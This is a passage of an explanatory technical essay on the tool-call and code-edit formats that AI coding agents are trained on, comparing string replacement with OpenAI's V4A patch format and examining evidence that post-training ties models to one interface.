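# Lock-in to the tool-call and code-edit formats used in agent training

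## How a model writes tool calls and code edits

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, such as by searching the web, running a program or changing a file. The model only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The software then carries out the call. Developers call this software the harness, though "scaffold" is the term in many papers. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use many of their calls to change files, which requires an edit format, a notation for stating what should change and where.

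Companies train their models on particular tool names, argument layouts and edit formats, and then advise customers to keep them. But a tool can run the same code under a different name, and several notations can express the same edit to a file. Lock-in here means that an agent's success depends on its interface (how it writes its actions) as well as on the actions themselves.

### A tool call is text

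Before a model can call a tool, the harness has to give it a tool schema, which contains the tool's name, a description in plain language, and a list of arguments with their types. The schema is usually written in JSON, a common text notation for named fields and values. For example, a weather tool in Anthropic's *Define tools* is named `get_weather` and has a required string argument, `location`, and an optional argument, `unit`, which must be either celsius or fahrenheit.

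Tool schemas reach the model as part of its prompt. Anthropic's servers build a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, from formatting instructions, the tool schemas and whatever the customer wrote. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, OpenAI also inserts schemas into the system message, "in a syntax the model has been trained on", and bills for the tokens. Ready-made tools also add tokens to the prompt, even though the customer sends no argument list for them. Anthropic's file editor adds 974 input tokens to a request on its newer models, according to Anthropic's *Text editor tool*. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Responses API Patches function*, reproduces the instructions that OpenAI's ready-made patch tool adds to the prompt.

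When the model calls a tool, it writes marker tokens that open the call, then the tool's name and arguments, then markers that close it. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, calls this "rather crude in-band signalling". Commands and ordinary prose share one stream of text, and a program picks out the commands by their markers. Anthropic's program does this with regular expressions.

The table of parsers in NVIDIA's *Tool call parsing Dynamo*, a guide to model-serving software, shows how the markers differ between model families. Qwen3-Coder writes XML-like tags with the function's name inside the tag, GLM-4.7 tags argument names and values separately, and Gemma 4 uses its own non-JSON grammar. Hugging Face, the main host of open models, had already faced this problem with the markers for ordinary chat. Its *Tool Use, Unified* describes the solution, a chat template for each model that turns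 a conversation into the text the model expects. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss, its open-weight model, will not work correctly without the company's "harmony" format.

The layout of a schema also changes what the model has to write. In its prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to write plain strings as they are and lists and objects as JSON. Claude can therefore write new code directly if a tool takes it as a plain string, but has to write it inside JSON if the tool takes a list of edits, each with old and new text. Inside JSON, every double quotation mark in the code needs a backslash before it, and every line break needs an escape code.

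A small repair shows the whole cycle. Anthropic's documentation includes `primes.py`, a 33-line Python program that lists prime numbers, and a user who reports a syntax error in it. The model calls the editor's `view` command with the file's path. The harness reads the file and sends back its contents with numbered lines. Line 19 opens a loop and lacks the colon that Python requires at the end:

```
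16  def get_primes(limit):
17      """Generate a list of prime numbers up to the given limit."""
18      primes = []
19      for num in range(2, limit + 1)
20          if is_prime(num):
21              primes.append(num)
22      return primes
```

The model now calls the editor's `str_replace` command with the path, the old text and the new text. The harness parses the call, checks the arguments, finds the old text in the file and replaces it with the new text. It then reports that it made exactly one replacement. The harness adds this report to the transcript, and the model writes either another call or a closing message to the user.

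If the model instead leaves out the path, it makes an off-schema call, one whose name or arguments the tool schema does not allow. The harness cannot run the call, so it returns an error message naming the missing argument, and the model tries again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude retries two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. Extra arguments can also make a call fail. Ronacher found that the coding agent Pi rejected calls from newer Claude models because they included made-up fields such as `requireUnique`, even though the replacement text was correct to the byte in the calls he inspected.

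A call can follow the schema and still fail. If the model copies the line number from the numbered listing, so that its old text begins with "19:", every argument is present and has the right type. But the file doesn't contain that text, so the harness returns a no-match error, and the model has to retry without the number. This failure and a schema error each add one turn, and they look the same in a log that only counts errors.

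### How post-training brings in a format

After general training on text, a model can continue a document but has no settled way of calling tools. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions two early research systems that learned to call them. Toolformer could use a calculator, two search engines, a calendar and other tools, and Gorilla was trained on 1,645 programming interfaces. Companies now teach tool use during post-training, the stage after general training, using two main methods.

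Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded examples. For agents the examples are trajectories, records of whole runs with their calls and results. Training adjusts the model to make each token that the recorded agent wrote more probable, given everything before it. Formally, it minimises

−Σ log p(wₜ | everything before wₜ),

where the sum runs over the agent's tokens wₜ. Nothing in this sum separates the repair from the notation. In the `primes.py` run the missing colon accounts for about one token, while the command name, the argument names and the punctuation between them account for many more, and each of those is a target in the same way. If every trajectory in the training set writes `old_str` at that point, `old_str` becomes by far the likeliest thing for the model to write there.

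In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying recorded ones, and a program scores them. For coding, the score often comes from running tests. Training then makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more probable and those of worse attempts less probable. In the simplest version, the update pushes the log-probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to the same number, the attempt's reward minus the average reward. Training therefore reinforces the tool-call and edit format of a successful attempt along with its reasoning.

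RL also needs a working harness to parse the calls and change the files, because otherwise no test can pass. Whoever sets up the training therefore has to choose at least one tool schema and one edit format. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* includes the patching program that the company used in training that model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, the later model trained primarily with a dedicated terminal tool. Anthropic has not published its training harness, but Ronacher infers that it includes Claude Code or something very similar. If a harness silently repairs a wrong argument name during training, the flawed call can still earn the full reward.

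A model's trained format is the tool schema or edit format used in its post-training. A model can have several, since either method allows a mixture. Trained formats also go out of date. Anthropic issued four dated versions of its editor tool between October 2024 and July 2025, and the one for Claude 4 removed the undo command and renamed the tool.

### One bug fix in three edit formats

The simplest way to repair line 19 is to rewrite all 33 lines of `primes.py` with the colon in place. Anthropic's editor has a `create` command that takes a path and the complete text. It is meant for new files, but a harness could let it overwrite an existing one. The edit hardly ever fails to apply, because the harness has no old text to match. But the model must reproduce the other 32 lines exactly, and if it drops a line or rewords a comment, that mistake goes into the new file.

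A string replacement quotes the exact old text and gives the new text. In Anthropic's editor the call names the `str_replace` command and puts the file, the old text and the new text into the arguments `path`, `old_str` and `new_str`. For this repair they hold:

```
file      "primes.py"
old text  "    for num in range(2, limit + 1)"
new text  "    for num in range(2, limit + 1):"
```

Here the model must reproduce one line, and Anthropic requires an exact match, including spaces and indentation, so a tab where the file has four spaces would break the match. The old text must also occur only once, but it need not be a full line. For example, `limit + 1)` would work because it appears in only one place in the program. The word `limit` alone appears six times, so Anthropic's sample harness code would reject it and report six matches. Other notations work on the same principle, including the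 search-and-replace blocks of the coding agent Aider, which put the old and new code one above the other between delimiters.

A patch format marks added and removed lines among lines of context. OpenAI's version goes by the name V4A, and its `apply_patch` tool reads it:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: primes.py
@@
 def get_primes(limit):
     """Generate a list of prime numbers up to the given limit."""
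     primes = []
-    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
+    for num in range(2, limit + 1):
         if is_prime(num):
             primes.append(num)
     return primes
*** End Patch
```

A minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign a line to add, and a space an unchanged line. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-4.1 specify three lines of context before and after each change by default. If those lines don't identify the location uniquely, the model can write the name of the enclosing class or function after the `@@`. Ordinary patches also include line numbers. Vaughan explains in *The V4A Diff Format* that V4A omits them because models get them wrong, especially once earlier edits have shifted the file.

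For this repair, the model must reproduce seven existing lines in the right order, put the right character in front of each, and write the opening and closing lines. But the matching is looser than in a string replacement. The program that OpenAI published with GPT-4.1 first looks for the quoted lines exactly as written. If it doesn't find them, it searches again ignoring spaces at the ends of lines, and then ignoring spaces at the beginnings too. If all three searches fail, the patch fails with an error that repeats the lines it could not find.

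If the model forgets the extra space before `primes = []`, the patch still works, because the line's own indentation serves as the marker. But forgetting it before `def get_primes(limit):` makes the whole patch invalid, because that line then begins with a letter. Spaces in the middle of a line must always match the file. OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the guide to the current tool, contains a mismatch of this kind. The sample file contains `fib(n - 1)` but the sample patch quotes `fib(n-1)`, so the GPT-4.1 program would reject the patch.

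An edit that matches more than one place in a file is more dangerous in V4A than in Anthropic's format. The GPT-4.1 patch program takes the first match and never checks for a second, so a patch with too little context can change the wrong place and count as a success. Feedback was also poor in the set-up that OpenAI used for its best GPT-4.1 score on a test of real software repairs. The output ended in "Done!" whether or not the patch had applied, and the model had to look for warnings above that word.

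The formats also differ in price. OpenAI suggests dividing the number of bytes by four for a cheap estimate of tokens, and on that rule the repair costs roughly this much, with argument names and patch markers included:

| Edit | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file rewrite | 870 | 220 |
| String replacement | 145 | 36 |
| V4A patch, three context lines each side | 320 | 80 |
| V4A patch, no context lines | 130 | 33 |

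Actual token counts depend on the model, and runs of spaces can take fewer tokens than counted here. Most of the difference between the patch and the string replacement comes from context lines, which depend partly on the instructions. The instructions in the forum post make these lines optional. If `primes.py` were ten times as long, the whole-file rewrite would take about ten times as many tokens, while the other edits would take the same number as before. But when a change touches nearly every line, the whole-file rewrite takes the fewest tokens of the three, because the string replacement and the patch both include the old and new versions of the changed code.

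### Asking for a schema and enforcing it

Putting a schema in the prompt does not guarantee that the model's output will match it. Ronacher writes that unless something constrains its output, the model is "merely following a learned convention". *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored below 40% on OpenAI's own test of complicated JSON schemas, while a GPT-4o model trained to follow such schemas scored 93%. OpenAI reached 100% only when it also blocked invalid output.

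The technique is constrained decoding. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the server draws the next token from that distribution. A constrained server first works out which tokens could continue the text without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of all others to zero and draws from the rest:

p′(w) = p(w) / (sum of p over the permitted tokens) if w is permitted, and 0 otherwise.

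The set of permitted tokens changes with every token the model writes. In OpenAI's example, a schema with a single field called `value`, an opening brace is valid at the start but not after the model has written the first letters of the field's name. To track what is valid, OpenAI converts each schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe structures nested to any depth. In an editing tool with this protection, a model that has finished the new text cannot go on to write `requireUnique`, because the server will not sample it.

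Valid JSON is a weaker guarantee than a match with the tool's schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* explains that the company's older JSON mode ensures only well-formed output, so a call without its path would still be allowed. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers but, without enforcement, might receive the word "two". Both companies let developers turn on schema enforcement for each tool. OpenAI recommends always leaving it on, but the shell tool it publishes for GPT-5.3-Codex has it switched off.

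Constrained decoding can enforce only what the grammar specifies. OpenAI supplies a grammar for V4A that lets the server guarantee a patch's opening line, its closing line and a legal character at the start of each line between them. The grammar permits any text after that character, so a patch is grammatical even if its context appears nowhere in `primes.py`. A string replacement whose old text begins with "19:" is also grammatical. Constrained decoding therefore prevents nearly all off-schema calls (a refusal or a cut-off at the length limit can still cause one), but it does not make the quoted code match the file.

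Constraining output to a grammar can also do harm. OpenAI warns that with an awkward grammar, a model may drift into long or repetitive output that is valid but wrong. In *OpenAI structured outputs*, Willison relays a similar warning from OpenAI that a model can keep producing valid text without ever closing the object until it reaches the length limit, and the customer pays for all of it. The mask doesn't change the model itself. A model that would have put most of its probability on a forbidden field still does so, and the server only blocks that choice at that token.

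Line 19 of `primes.py` needs a colon, whatever the edit format. A model that makes this fix correctly as a string replacement but writes a faulty V4A patch evidently understands the bug. Perhaps it is good at repairing code in general and lacks only practice in writing patches. It may instead have learned to repair code through one notation, so that part of the skill doesn't transfer to others. Or the patch may be harder to write, regardless of training.

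## The case for keeping the format a model was trained on

A company building a coding agent can choose an edit format without knowing which of these explanations is right. If a model writes string replacements well and patches badly, the obvious choice is to give it a string-replacement tool. OpenAI gives its customers similar advice, and Cursor, a code editor that runs models from several companies, follows the same policy. Both attribute the difference to training and hold that a developer who replaces the trained format gets a worse product.

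### OpenAI's advice since 2025

The advice to use the format a model was trained on was mild at first. In April 2025, OpenAI published V4A, a format for diffs (descriptions of the differences between two versions of a file), in its guide to GPT-4.1. It told developers that it had trained the model extensively on V4A. It called V4A "one recommended diff format" and offered it mainly so that newcomers would not have to guess how to design their own. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 could write any diff format well if the prompt gave clear instructions and examples.

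OpenAI even suggested two alternatives that had high success rates in its tests. One is Aider's search-and-replace blocks, and the other puts the file path, old code and new code between XML-like tags. OpenAI noted that both formats leave out line numbers and give the exact old and new code with clear delimiters. A model could benefit from those features without having seen either format in training. OpenAI published no success rates for V4A or the alternatives, so it is unclear whether V4A did better, or by how much.

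Although OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 on the V4A format, its sample prompt still included the full rules and a worked example. OpenAI described the format there as "unique to this task" and told the model to "pay careful attention to these instructions".

Developers could send tool schemas through a dedicated field of the request, or paste them into the system prompt and write their own parser for the calls. OpenAI recommended the dedicated field because it keeps the model "in distribution", meaning that the text it reads and writes resembles its training data. In OpenAI's experiments, the dedicated field raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs, by 2%. This is the guide's only figure on the effect of familiarity.

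That gain is small and may be partly noise. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems, and that score on 500 problems has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI did not say how many runs it averaged. By comparison, three short prompt reminders (to keep going until the problem is solved, to use tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each call) raised the score by close to 20%.

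By November 2025 OpenAI had built the patch tool into its API. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) describes the model as post-trained on specific tools common in coding, and advises anyone building a coding agent to move to the new `apply_patch` tool, which cut the rate of failed patches by 35% in OpenAI's testing. *Using GPT-5.1*, a later version of the guide, repeats the advice and the figure.

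The 35% figure comes from comparing two versions of `apply_patch`, so it doesn't show what happens when a model leaves the patch format. The version in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide took the patch as a JSON string, which required escaping, while the new version takes free text. Less escaping could account for much of the improvement even if the model was equally good at writing the patch format in both cases.

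OpenAI also left out the starting failure rate. If 10% of patches failed before the change, an agent making 20 edits would have averaged 1.3 failures afterward instead of 2. If only 1% failed, the average would have dropped from 0.2 to 0.13, and few users would have noticed the difference.

The firmest advice is for OpenAI's Codex models. In *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, Willison quotes OpenAI's recommendation to use this family, unlike the general-purpose GPT-5.1, only for agentic coding "in Codex or Codex-like environments". For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI "strongly recommend[s]" its exact `apply_patch` implementation because it trained the model to excel at that format. It calls updating the tools "a major lever" for performance. Developers with prompts and tools built for other models can expect to change more than those who already have a working Codex set-up.

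OpenAI is more relaxed about tools that wrap a terminal command, such as a `list_dir` tool in place of `ls`. These generally work well, and work best when their name, arguments and output stay close to those of the command. In one example, OpenAI added a `git` tool and told the model to use only that for git work, which was enough to stop the model from running git through the terminal.

OpenAI says web search, memory and other custom tools can also work, but they take more tuning because it hasn't necessarily trained the model on them. It recommends clear names, such as `semantic_search` instead of `search`, and examples of good and bad use. It also suggests making the results look different from those of ripgrep, a text-search program whose output is familiar to the model, so that the model doesn't revert to its usual behavior.

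OpenAI also recommends two practices for what the harness sends back, so that the model's input stays in distribution. If the model makes two calls at once, both calls should come before both results in the transcript. If a tool returns more than 10,000 tokens, the harness should cut out the middle and keep equal amounts from the beginning and the end. OpenAI gives no figure for how much either practice helps. It also warns of "significant performance degradation" if the harness drops the labels that separate the model's running commentary from its final answer.

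OpenAI's advice for its newer models, in *Using GPT-6*, covers initiative, writing style, delegation and testing, but not edit formats. *GPT-6 Astra*, also from OpenAI, still lists the patch tool among the tools that the model supports. Perhaps the newer models cope better with other formats, or perhaps OpenAI saw no need to repeat advice that the built-in tool makes easy to follow.

### A patch tool without a schema

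To use the built-in patch tool, the developer sends only its type, where an ordinary tool would need a full schema:

```
tools = [{"type": "apply_patch"}]
```

OpenAI explains that developers don't provide an input schema because "the model knows how to construct operation objects". Each operation creates, updates or deletes one file. To repair `primes.py`, the model could return this:

```
type  update_file
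path  primes.py
diff  @@
      -    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
      +    for num in range(2, limit + 1):
```

The developer's harness still has to apply the patch and report the operation as "completed" or "failed". OpenAI advises adding a message that helps the model recover, such as a note that the file doesn't exist.

Anthropic's ready-made file editor also works without an argument list from the customer. For gpt-oss, the harmony format is closer to a requirement than a recommendation.

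OpenAI's GPT-5.1 guide says that the API manages the description of the patch tool so that developers don't have to write one, although OpenAI's explanation makes it sound as if the model needs none. The description transcribed in the forum post *Responses API Patches function* includes the V4A rules, examples and the whole grammar. If the transcript is accurate, the model receives these rules on every request. The missing schema is therefore poor evidence of how well the model would write V4A from training alone.

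OpenAI's alternative set-up for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the developer defines the patch tool and supplies the grammar, gives a better clue. OpenAI's sample tool has a different name, `apply_patch_grammar`, and a two-sentence description that doesn't explain V4A. The grammar permits context lines but doesn't require any. In the sample output, the model still gives three lines of context on each side of the change, which is the default in OpenAI's instructions for GPT-4.1. This is only one example, and although training on V4A would explain it, so would the ordinary patches in public code, which also have three lines of context by default.

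The forum post is mainly a complaint that developers can't control the built-in instructions, which may conflict with their own. For instance, the instructions require relative file paths, which don't suit the author's application. They also tell the model that no other method of applying a patch will work, which could discourage it from using an editing tool that the developer has added.

Even the names of the actions differ. The built-in instructions use Add File, Update File and Delete File, while OpenAI's documentation uses `create_file`, `update_file` and `delete_file`. Presumably OpenAI's server translates the model's patch into the documented form. A developer who writes prompts from the documentation would then use terms that aren't in the model's own instructions. The author calls such hidden language "sabotage". Developers can avoid some of the problem by defining the patch tool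 themselves, but then they have to write and maintain its description.

### Codex models inside and outside Codex

In February 2026 Gabriel Chua, a developer experience engineer at OpenAI, said that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness", which Chua defines as "the collection of instructions and tools" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *How I think about Codex*). This training goes well beyond file editing. According to Chua, the models learn to work with the harness's tools, execution loops, checking of results and compaction, which shortens a long conversation to free up space. OpenAI also shapes the harness around how the models plan, call tools and recover from failure. Willison writes that this is the first acknowledgement of such training he has seen from an OpenAI insider.

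A Codex model may do well with Codex's tools because it learned them, or because OpenAI's engineers adjusted the tools to suit the model. Chua describes both processes. The quoted statement doesn't include an estimate of how much worse a Codex model does in another harness.

Even inside Codex, the model didn't always use the patch tool. According to a note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a fork of the Codex code, roughly 22% of file edits in three test scenarios used something other than a plain `apply_patch` call before a change to the agent's prompt. The figure is an estimate because the model edited files in so many unusual ways. One scenario was to rename Codex throughout its own code, where a script that replaces every occurrence can be quicker than patching each file.

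OpenAI gives the firmest advice to keep the format a model was trained on, but it allows exceptions in its prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex. There it tells the model not to use `apply_patch` where scripting is more efficient, and to feel free to try other methods if a patch doesn't work well.

In *GPT 5.1 Codex models*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that Codex models kept trying to read files with Python instead of a tool call, on a computer that didn't have Python. An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company was working with Cursor to optimise GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for Cursor's harness. Cursor instead described the work as optimising its harness for the model.

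ZenML's *Optimizing Agent Harness for OpenAI Codex Models in Production* (2025) summarises Cursor's account of adapting its agent harness to the Codex models. OpenAI trained these models with few dedicated tools, so they learned to search, read and edit through shell commands, sometimes using a short Python script for difficult edits. Cursor wanted the models to call its own tools, which are safer and work better in a graphical editor, so it renamed and redefined those tools to resemble shell commands. For example, it aligned the name of its search tool with `rg`, the ripgrep command. It also told the model to prefer a tool over a shell command whenever a suitable tool exists. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex includes almost the same sentence.

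Cursor moved its tools partway towards the interface used in training and used instructions to handle the remaining differences. A tool schema wasn't always enough to get the model to use an unfamiliar tool. For example, Codex didn't consistently call `read_lints`, which reports likely errors in code, until Cursor spelled out when to call it.

Cursor applied the new tool names to every model in its harness. Most of those models had never trained in Codex, so Cursor presumably expected them to handle the names or even benefit from them. Shell commands are common in the public text that language models learn from, so `rg` may be a good name for a model regardless of the tools it used in post-training. Cursor may also have wanted to maintain only one set of names.

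ZenML found no figures for the effect of renaming tools, but it does report one for another part of the harness. Codex models write down their reasoning between tool calls, and the harness is supposed to pass it back to them. When Cursor dropped this reasoning, GPT-5-Codex did 30% worse on Cursor's internal benchmark. OpenAI had found a loss of only 3% for the general-purpose GPT-5 on SWE-bench. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks differ, but it fits the idea that specialised training can make a model more sensitive to its harness. However, dropping the reasoning also removes the model's plan, which renaming a tool or changing the edit format doesn't do.

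### A different editor for each model

Cursor gives each model the tool format it was trained on, as Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* (April 2026). They write that OpenAI trains its models to edit with patches, while Anthropic trains its models on string replacement. They add that either model could use either tool, but that the unfamiliar one "costs extra reasoning tokens and produces more mistakes".

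OpenHands, which makes a toolkit for building software agents, offers a similar choice. Developers can turn on a GPT-5 preset that replaces the standard "claude-style" file editor with a patch tool. Under the default preset, GPT-5 gets the Claude-style editor, so OpenHands evidently considers that combination usable.

Cursor's claim is more informative than OpenAI's because it covers two families of models trained on different edit formats. If string replacement were simply easier to write, both families would do better with it. Heule and Katz say that each family does better with the format it was trained on, which a difference in difficulty can't explain by itself.

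Such a comparison would separate the two effects. Suppose that familiarity with a format raises a model's success rate by f percentage points, and that using patches lowers it by d points because they are harder to write. An OpenAI model then gains f − d points by using patches instead of string replacement, and Claude gains f + d points by using string replacement instead of patches. The average of the two gains is f, the effect of familiarity. This assumes that f and d are the same for both models.

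Heule and Katz publish none of the numbers that this calculation needs, although Cursor is well placed to collect them. It has an internal benchmark, tests competing versions of its harness on real users, and tracks how much of the agent's code they keep. It also calculates a normal error rate for each tool and each model, and counts invalid arguments separately from problems such as timeouts. Its claim about unfamiliar formats may well rest on good data, but readers can't tell whether such a format uses 1% more tokens or 50% more.

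Heule and Katz write that an agent can often correct a failed call, but that the error stays in its context, where it wastes tokens and makes later decisions worse. They call this "context rot". A slightly higher rate of failed edits could therefore do more damage in a long session than in a short one, and a benchmark of short tasks would underestimate the damage.

Matching the tools to the model becomes harder when a user switches models mid-conversation. Suppose Claude has been repairing `primes.py` with string replacements and the user switches to an OpenAI model. Cursor brings in the new model's prompt and patch tool, but every earlier edit in the transcript is still a string replacement. Cursor therefore adds instructions that tell the model it is taking over from another one and steer it away from tools that appear in the history but not in its own set.

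The need for these instructions suggests that training isn't the only reason a model uses a particular format. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompt, and a transcript full of `str_replace` calls is a strong pattern. If the new model copied one of these calls, it would be making an off-schema call with a tool it may never have been trained on. Someone reading the error log could easily mistake this for an effect of post-training.

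Switching models mid-conversation has other drawbacks. Model providers store the processed conversation to avoid reprocessing it, but another model can't use that stored copy, so its first turn is slower and more expensive. Cursor has tried summarising the conversation at the switch, which reduces the delay and expense but can lose important details of a complex task. It generally recommends staying with one model for a whole conversation. Users who want a second model can run it as a subagent, a separate agent that starts with a fresh context.

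### Sound advice on thin evidence

OpenAI and Cursor give no figures that compare two edit formats in the same model, but the advice to keep the trained format could still be sound. V4A is very easy to adopt for a developer who uses only OpenAI's models, because OpenAI has published the format, a grammar for it, a program that applies the patches and the whole Codex harness. Even a tiny gain would justify using them, so the strength of the recommendation is little evidence of how much a developer would lose by ignoring it.

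Keeping each model's trained format takes more work for a company that supports several models. Cursor has to maintain more than one editing tool, write different prompts for different models and handle switches between them. Its willingness to do this is some evidence that familiar formats are worth having. But Cursor spends weeks customising its harness for each new model and changes prompts, tools and other details together, so the editing tool could account for much of the improvement or hardly any of it.

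OpenAI has a commercial interest in this policy, because an agent designed around the patch tool built into its API takes more work to move to a competitor's model. Cursor sells access to models from several companies and would save effort if one edit tool worked for all of them. Its support is therefore stronger evidence for the policy than OpenAI's, although Cursor also has a reason to advertise how carefully it tunes its harness.

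OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.1 give the best published hint about how much a model loses by switching formats. If two other edit formats had high success rates, that model can't have lost much by switching from V4A, at least when the prompt explained the alternative. But those tests date from April 2025. Chua's statement concerns later models that OpenAI trained inside a particular harness, and Ronacher's rejected calls came from newer Claude models, so the loss may have grown since then.

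## The case that training ties a model's skill to one interface

OpenAI and Cursor recommend using the format a model was trained on because the model does best with it. More worryingly, post-training may make a model worse than its predecessors at every other format. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Ronacher found it exceptionally good at adapting to other edit tools and concluded that models were on course to accept any tool schema that came with good instructions. But by July 2026, two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, were making mistakes in the coding agent Pi that older Claude models did not make.

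### Invented fields in Pi's edit tool

*What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) describes Pi, a coding agent with deliberately few features. Pi connects one agent loop to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies, and the loop validates and runs tool calls. Pi's edit tool takes a file path and a list named `edits`, so one call can make several string replacements. Each entry has the fields `oldText` and `newText`.

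The newer Claude models sometimes add a third. In the repair of `primes.py`, the fault would look like this:

```
{
  "path": "primes.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "    for num in range(2, limit + 1)",
      "newText": "    for num in range(2, limit + 1):",
      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

Pi could make this edit correctly by ignoring the last field, but it rejects the whole call instead.

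Ronacher lists 16 invented names. Some concern matching, such as `unique`, `requireUnique`, `matchCase` and `forceMatchCount`. Others add a second pair of texts, `oldText2` and `newText2`, which were both empty in one example. Names such as `cost`, `notes` and `children` have no obvious connection to replacing text. One call contained `event.0.additionalProperties`, which includes the JSON Schema keyword for allowing or forbidding extra fields.

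The fault depends heavily on what came earlier in the conversation. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. It appeared after the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and composed an edit of several lines, and only in some transcripts. Ronacher could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis. When he continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Turning on Anthropic's strict mode, which enforces the schema during generation, eliminated the failures.

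If a fifth of edit calls failed, an agent would need 50 calls on average to make 40 successful edits. If a tenth failed, it would need about 44. Each failed call also wastes the code inside it, which can be hundreds of tokens long.

Ronacher doesn't report how many times he ran each condition, which matters more for the effect of removing the reasoning than for the strict-mode result. With 50 runs per condition, a drop from 10 failures (20%) to 5 (10%) could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points. Far fewer runs would be enough to support the strict-mode result. If the failure rate had stayed at 20%, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs would be only about 1%.

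If the effect of the earlier reasoning is real, training alone does not easily explain it, because the model's weights were the same with and without that reasoning. Training may determine how prone a model is to adding a field, but the transcript also affects whether it does.

### How a forgiving harness could preserve the habit

Ronacher's main hypothesis concerns Claude Code, which is closed source, though users can inspect a compressed version of the program. Claude Code accepts `old_str` where the schema specifies `old_string`, and `path` where it specifies `file_path`. It also converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken Unicode escapes and silently drops unknown fields. If part of a tool call leaks into the text meant for the user, Claude Code detects this and has the model try again.

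If Anthropic left these repairs in place during reinforcement learning, as Ronacher suspects, a call with a stray field would complete the task as well as a clean one.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task and earns 1 point if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Five attempts pass, and two of those contain a stray `requireUnique` that the harness drops. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, so all five successful attempts have an advantage of 0.375. Training therefore reinforces the tokens of `requireUnique` with the same weight as those of the corrected code.

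A stricter training harness would help only in some cases. The table gives the advantage of each attempt if the harness repairs the stray field and if it rejects the call. After a rejection, the model may retry and pass, or run out of turns and fail. The last column assumes that the model retries and passes but loses 0.1 points for the rejected call.

| Attempts | Call repaired | Rejected, then passes | Rejected, then fails | Passes with penalty |
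|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clean, tests pass | +0.375 | +0.375 | +0.625 | +0.4 |
| 2 with a stray field | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.375 | +0.3 |
| 3 clean, tests fail | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.375 | −0.6 |

If a model recovers from a rejected call without losing reward, training reinforces that call as much as it would have reinforced a repaired one. Training discourages stray fields only if the rejection sometimes makes the attempt fail or the reward penalizes bad calls. Some training recipes score the format. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) builds on a recipe that rewards correct calls and correct format.

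This argument explains how a bad habit could survive training, but not where it came from. In this group of eight, the attempts with a stray field happened to do better than the clean ones. If the field doesn't affect whether the tests pass, calls with and without it have the same average advantage over many groups, so training neither strengthens nor weakens the habit.

### A choice between a brace and a comma

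Ronacher suspects that source is the shape of Claude Code's edit tool. Its call is flat, with the arguments `file_path`, `old_string` and `new_string` and an optional `replace_all` flag. He guesses that Opus 4.8 has learned that an edit may have one extra optional field. Pi's schema has no such field, so the model has no learned name for it and makes up a plausible one each time. That would explain why the failures produce dozens of different names instead of repeating one.

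The stray fields appear just after the model has finished `newText`, which may be several hundred tokens of escaped code. The model must then write either a closing brace, which ends the entry, or a comma, which introduces another field. Ronacher calls this the point of highest entropy in the task, meaning the next token is least certain there.

JSON doesn't permit a comma directly before a closing brace, so a model that wrongly writes a comma after what should be the last field must add another field to keep the JSON valid. Even a small probability of that comma is therefore enough to produce a complete, plausible field that nobody requested.

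The invented names partly support this guess. `unique`, `requireUnique` and `forceMatchCount` all concern how many matches an edit may have, as does Claude Code's `replace_all`. But `cost` and `children` don't fit, and Ronacher's list lacks `replace_all` itself, the name one would most expect from a model trained on Claude Code. The habit would also have to carry over from one notation to another, because Ronacher believes that Claude writes flat arguments between tags in Claude Code, which would leave no choice between a brace and a comma after `new_string`.

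The two halves of the explanation also lead to different predictions. If a forgiving harness has only made Claude careless about extra fields, the stray fields should turn up in Claude Code as well, where users never notice them. If the cause is a strong expectation of Claude Code's schema, they should turn up mainly in harnesses with a different one. Pi users would see the same rejections either way, but in the first case Claude would write calls equally well (or badly) in every harness, and only the software's tolerance would differ.

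Calls recorded in Claude Code before any repair would settle which it is. Anthropic probably has some of this data, since Claude Code reports leaked call markup to the company. The number of repairs also suggests that Claude's calls are sometimes malformed even in Anthropic's own harness.

### Reading a tool's description or recognising its name

A model could come to depend on its training interface even if every call it made were well formed. Tajdini and colleagues make the general argument with an agent that looks up weather forecasts. The agent might read each tool's description and pick the one that suits the question, or it might pick the tool with the familiar name or the familiar place in the list. As long as the interface stays the same, all these policies make the same calls and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor reading the descriptions.

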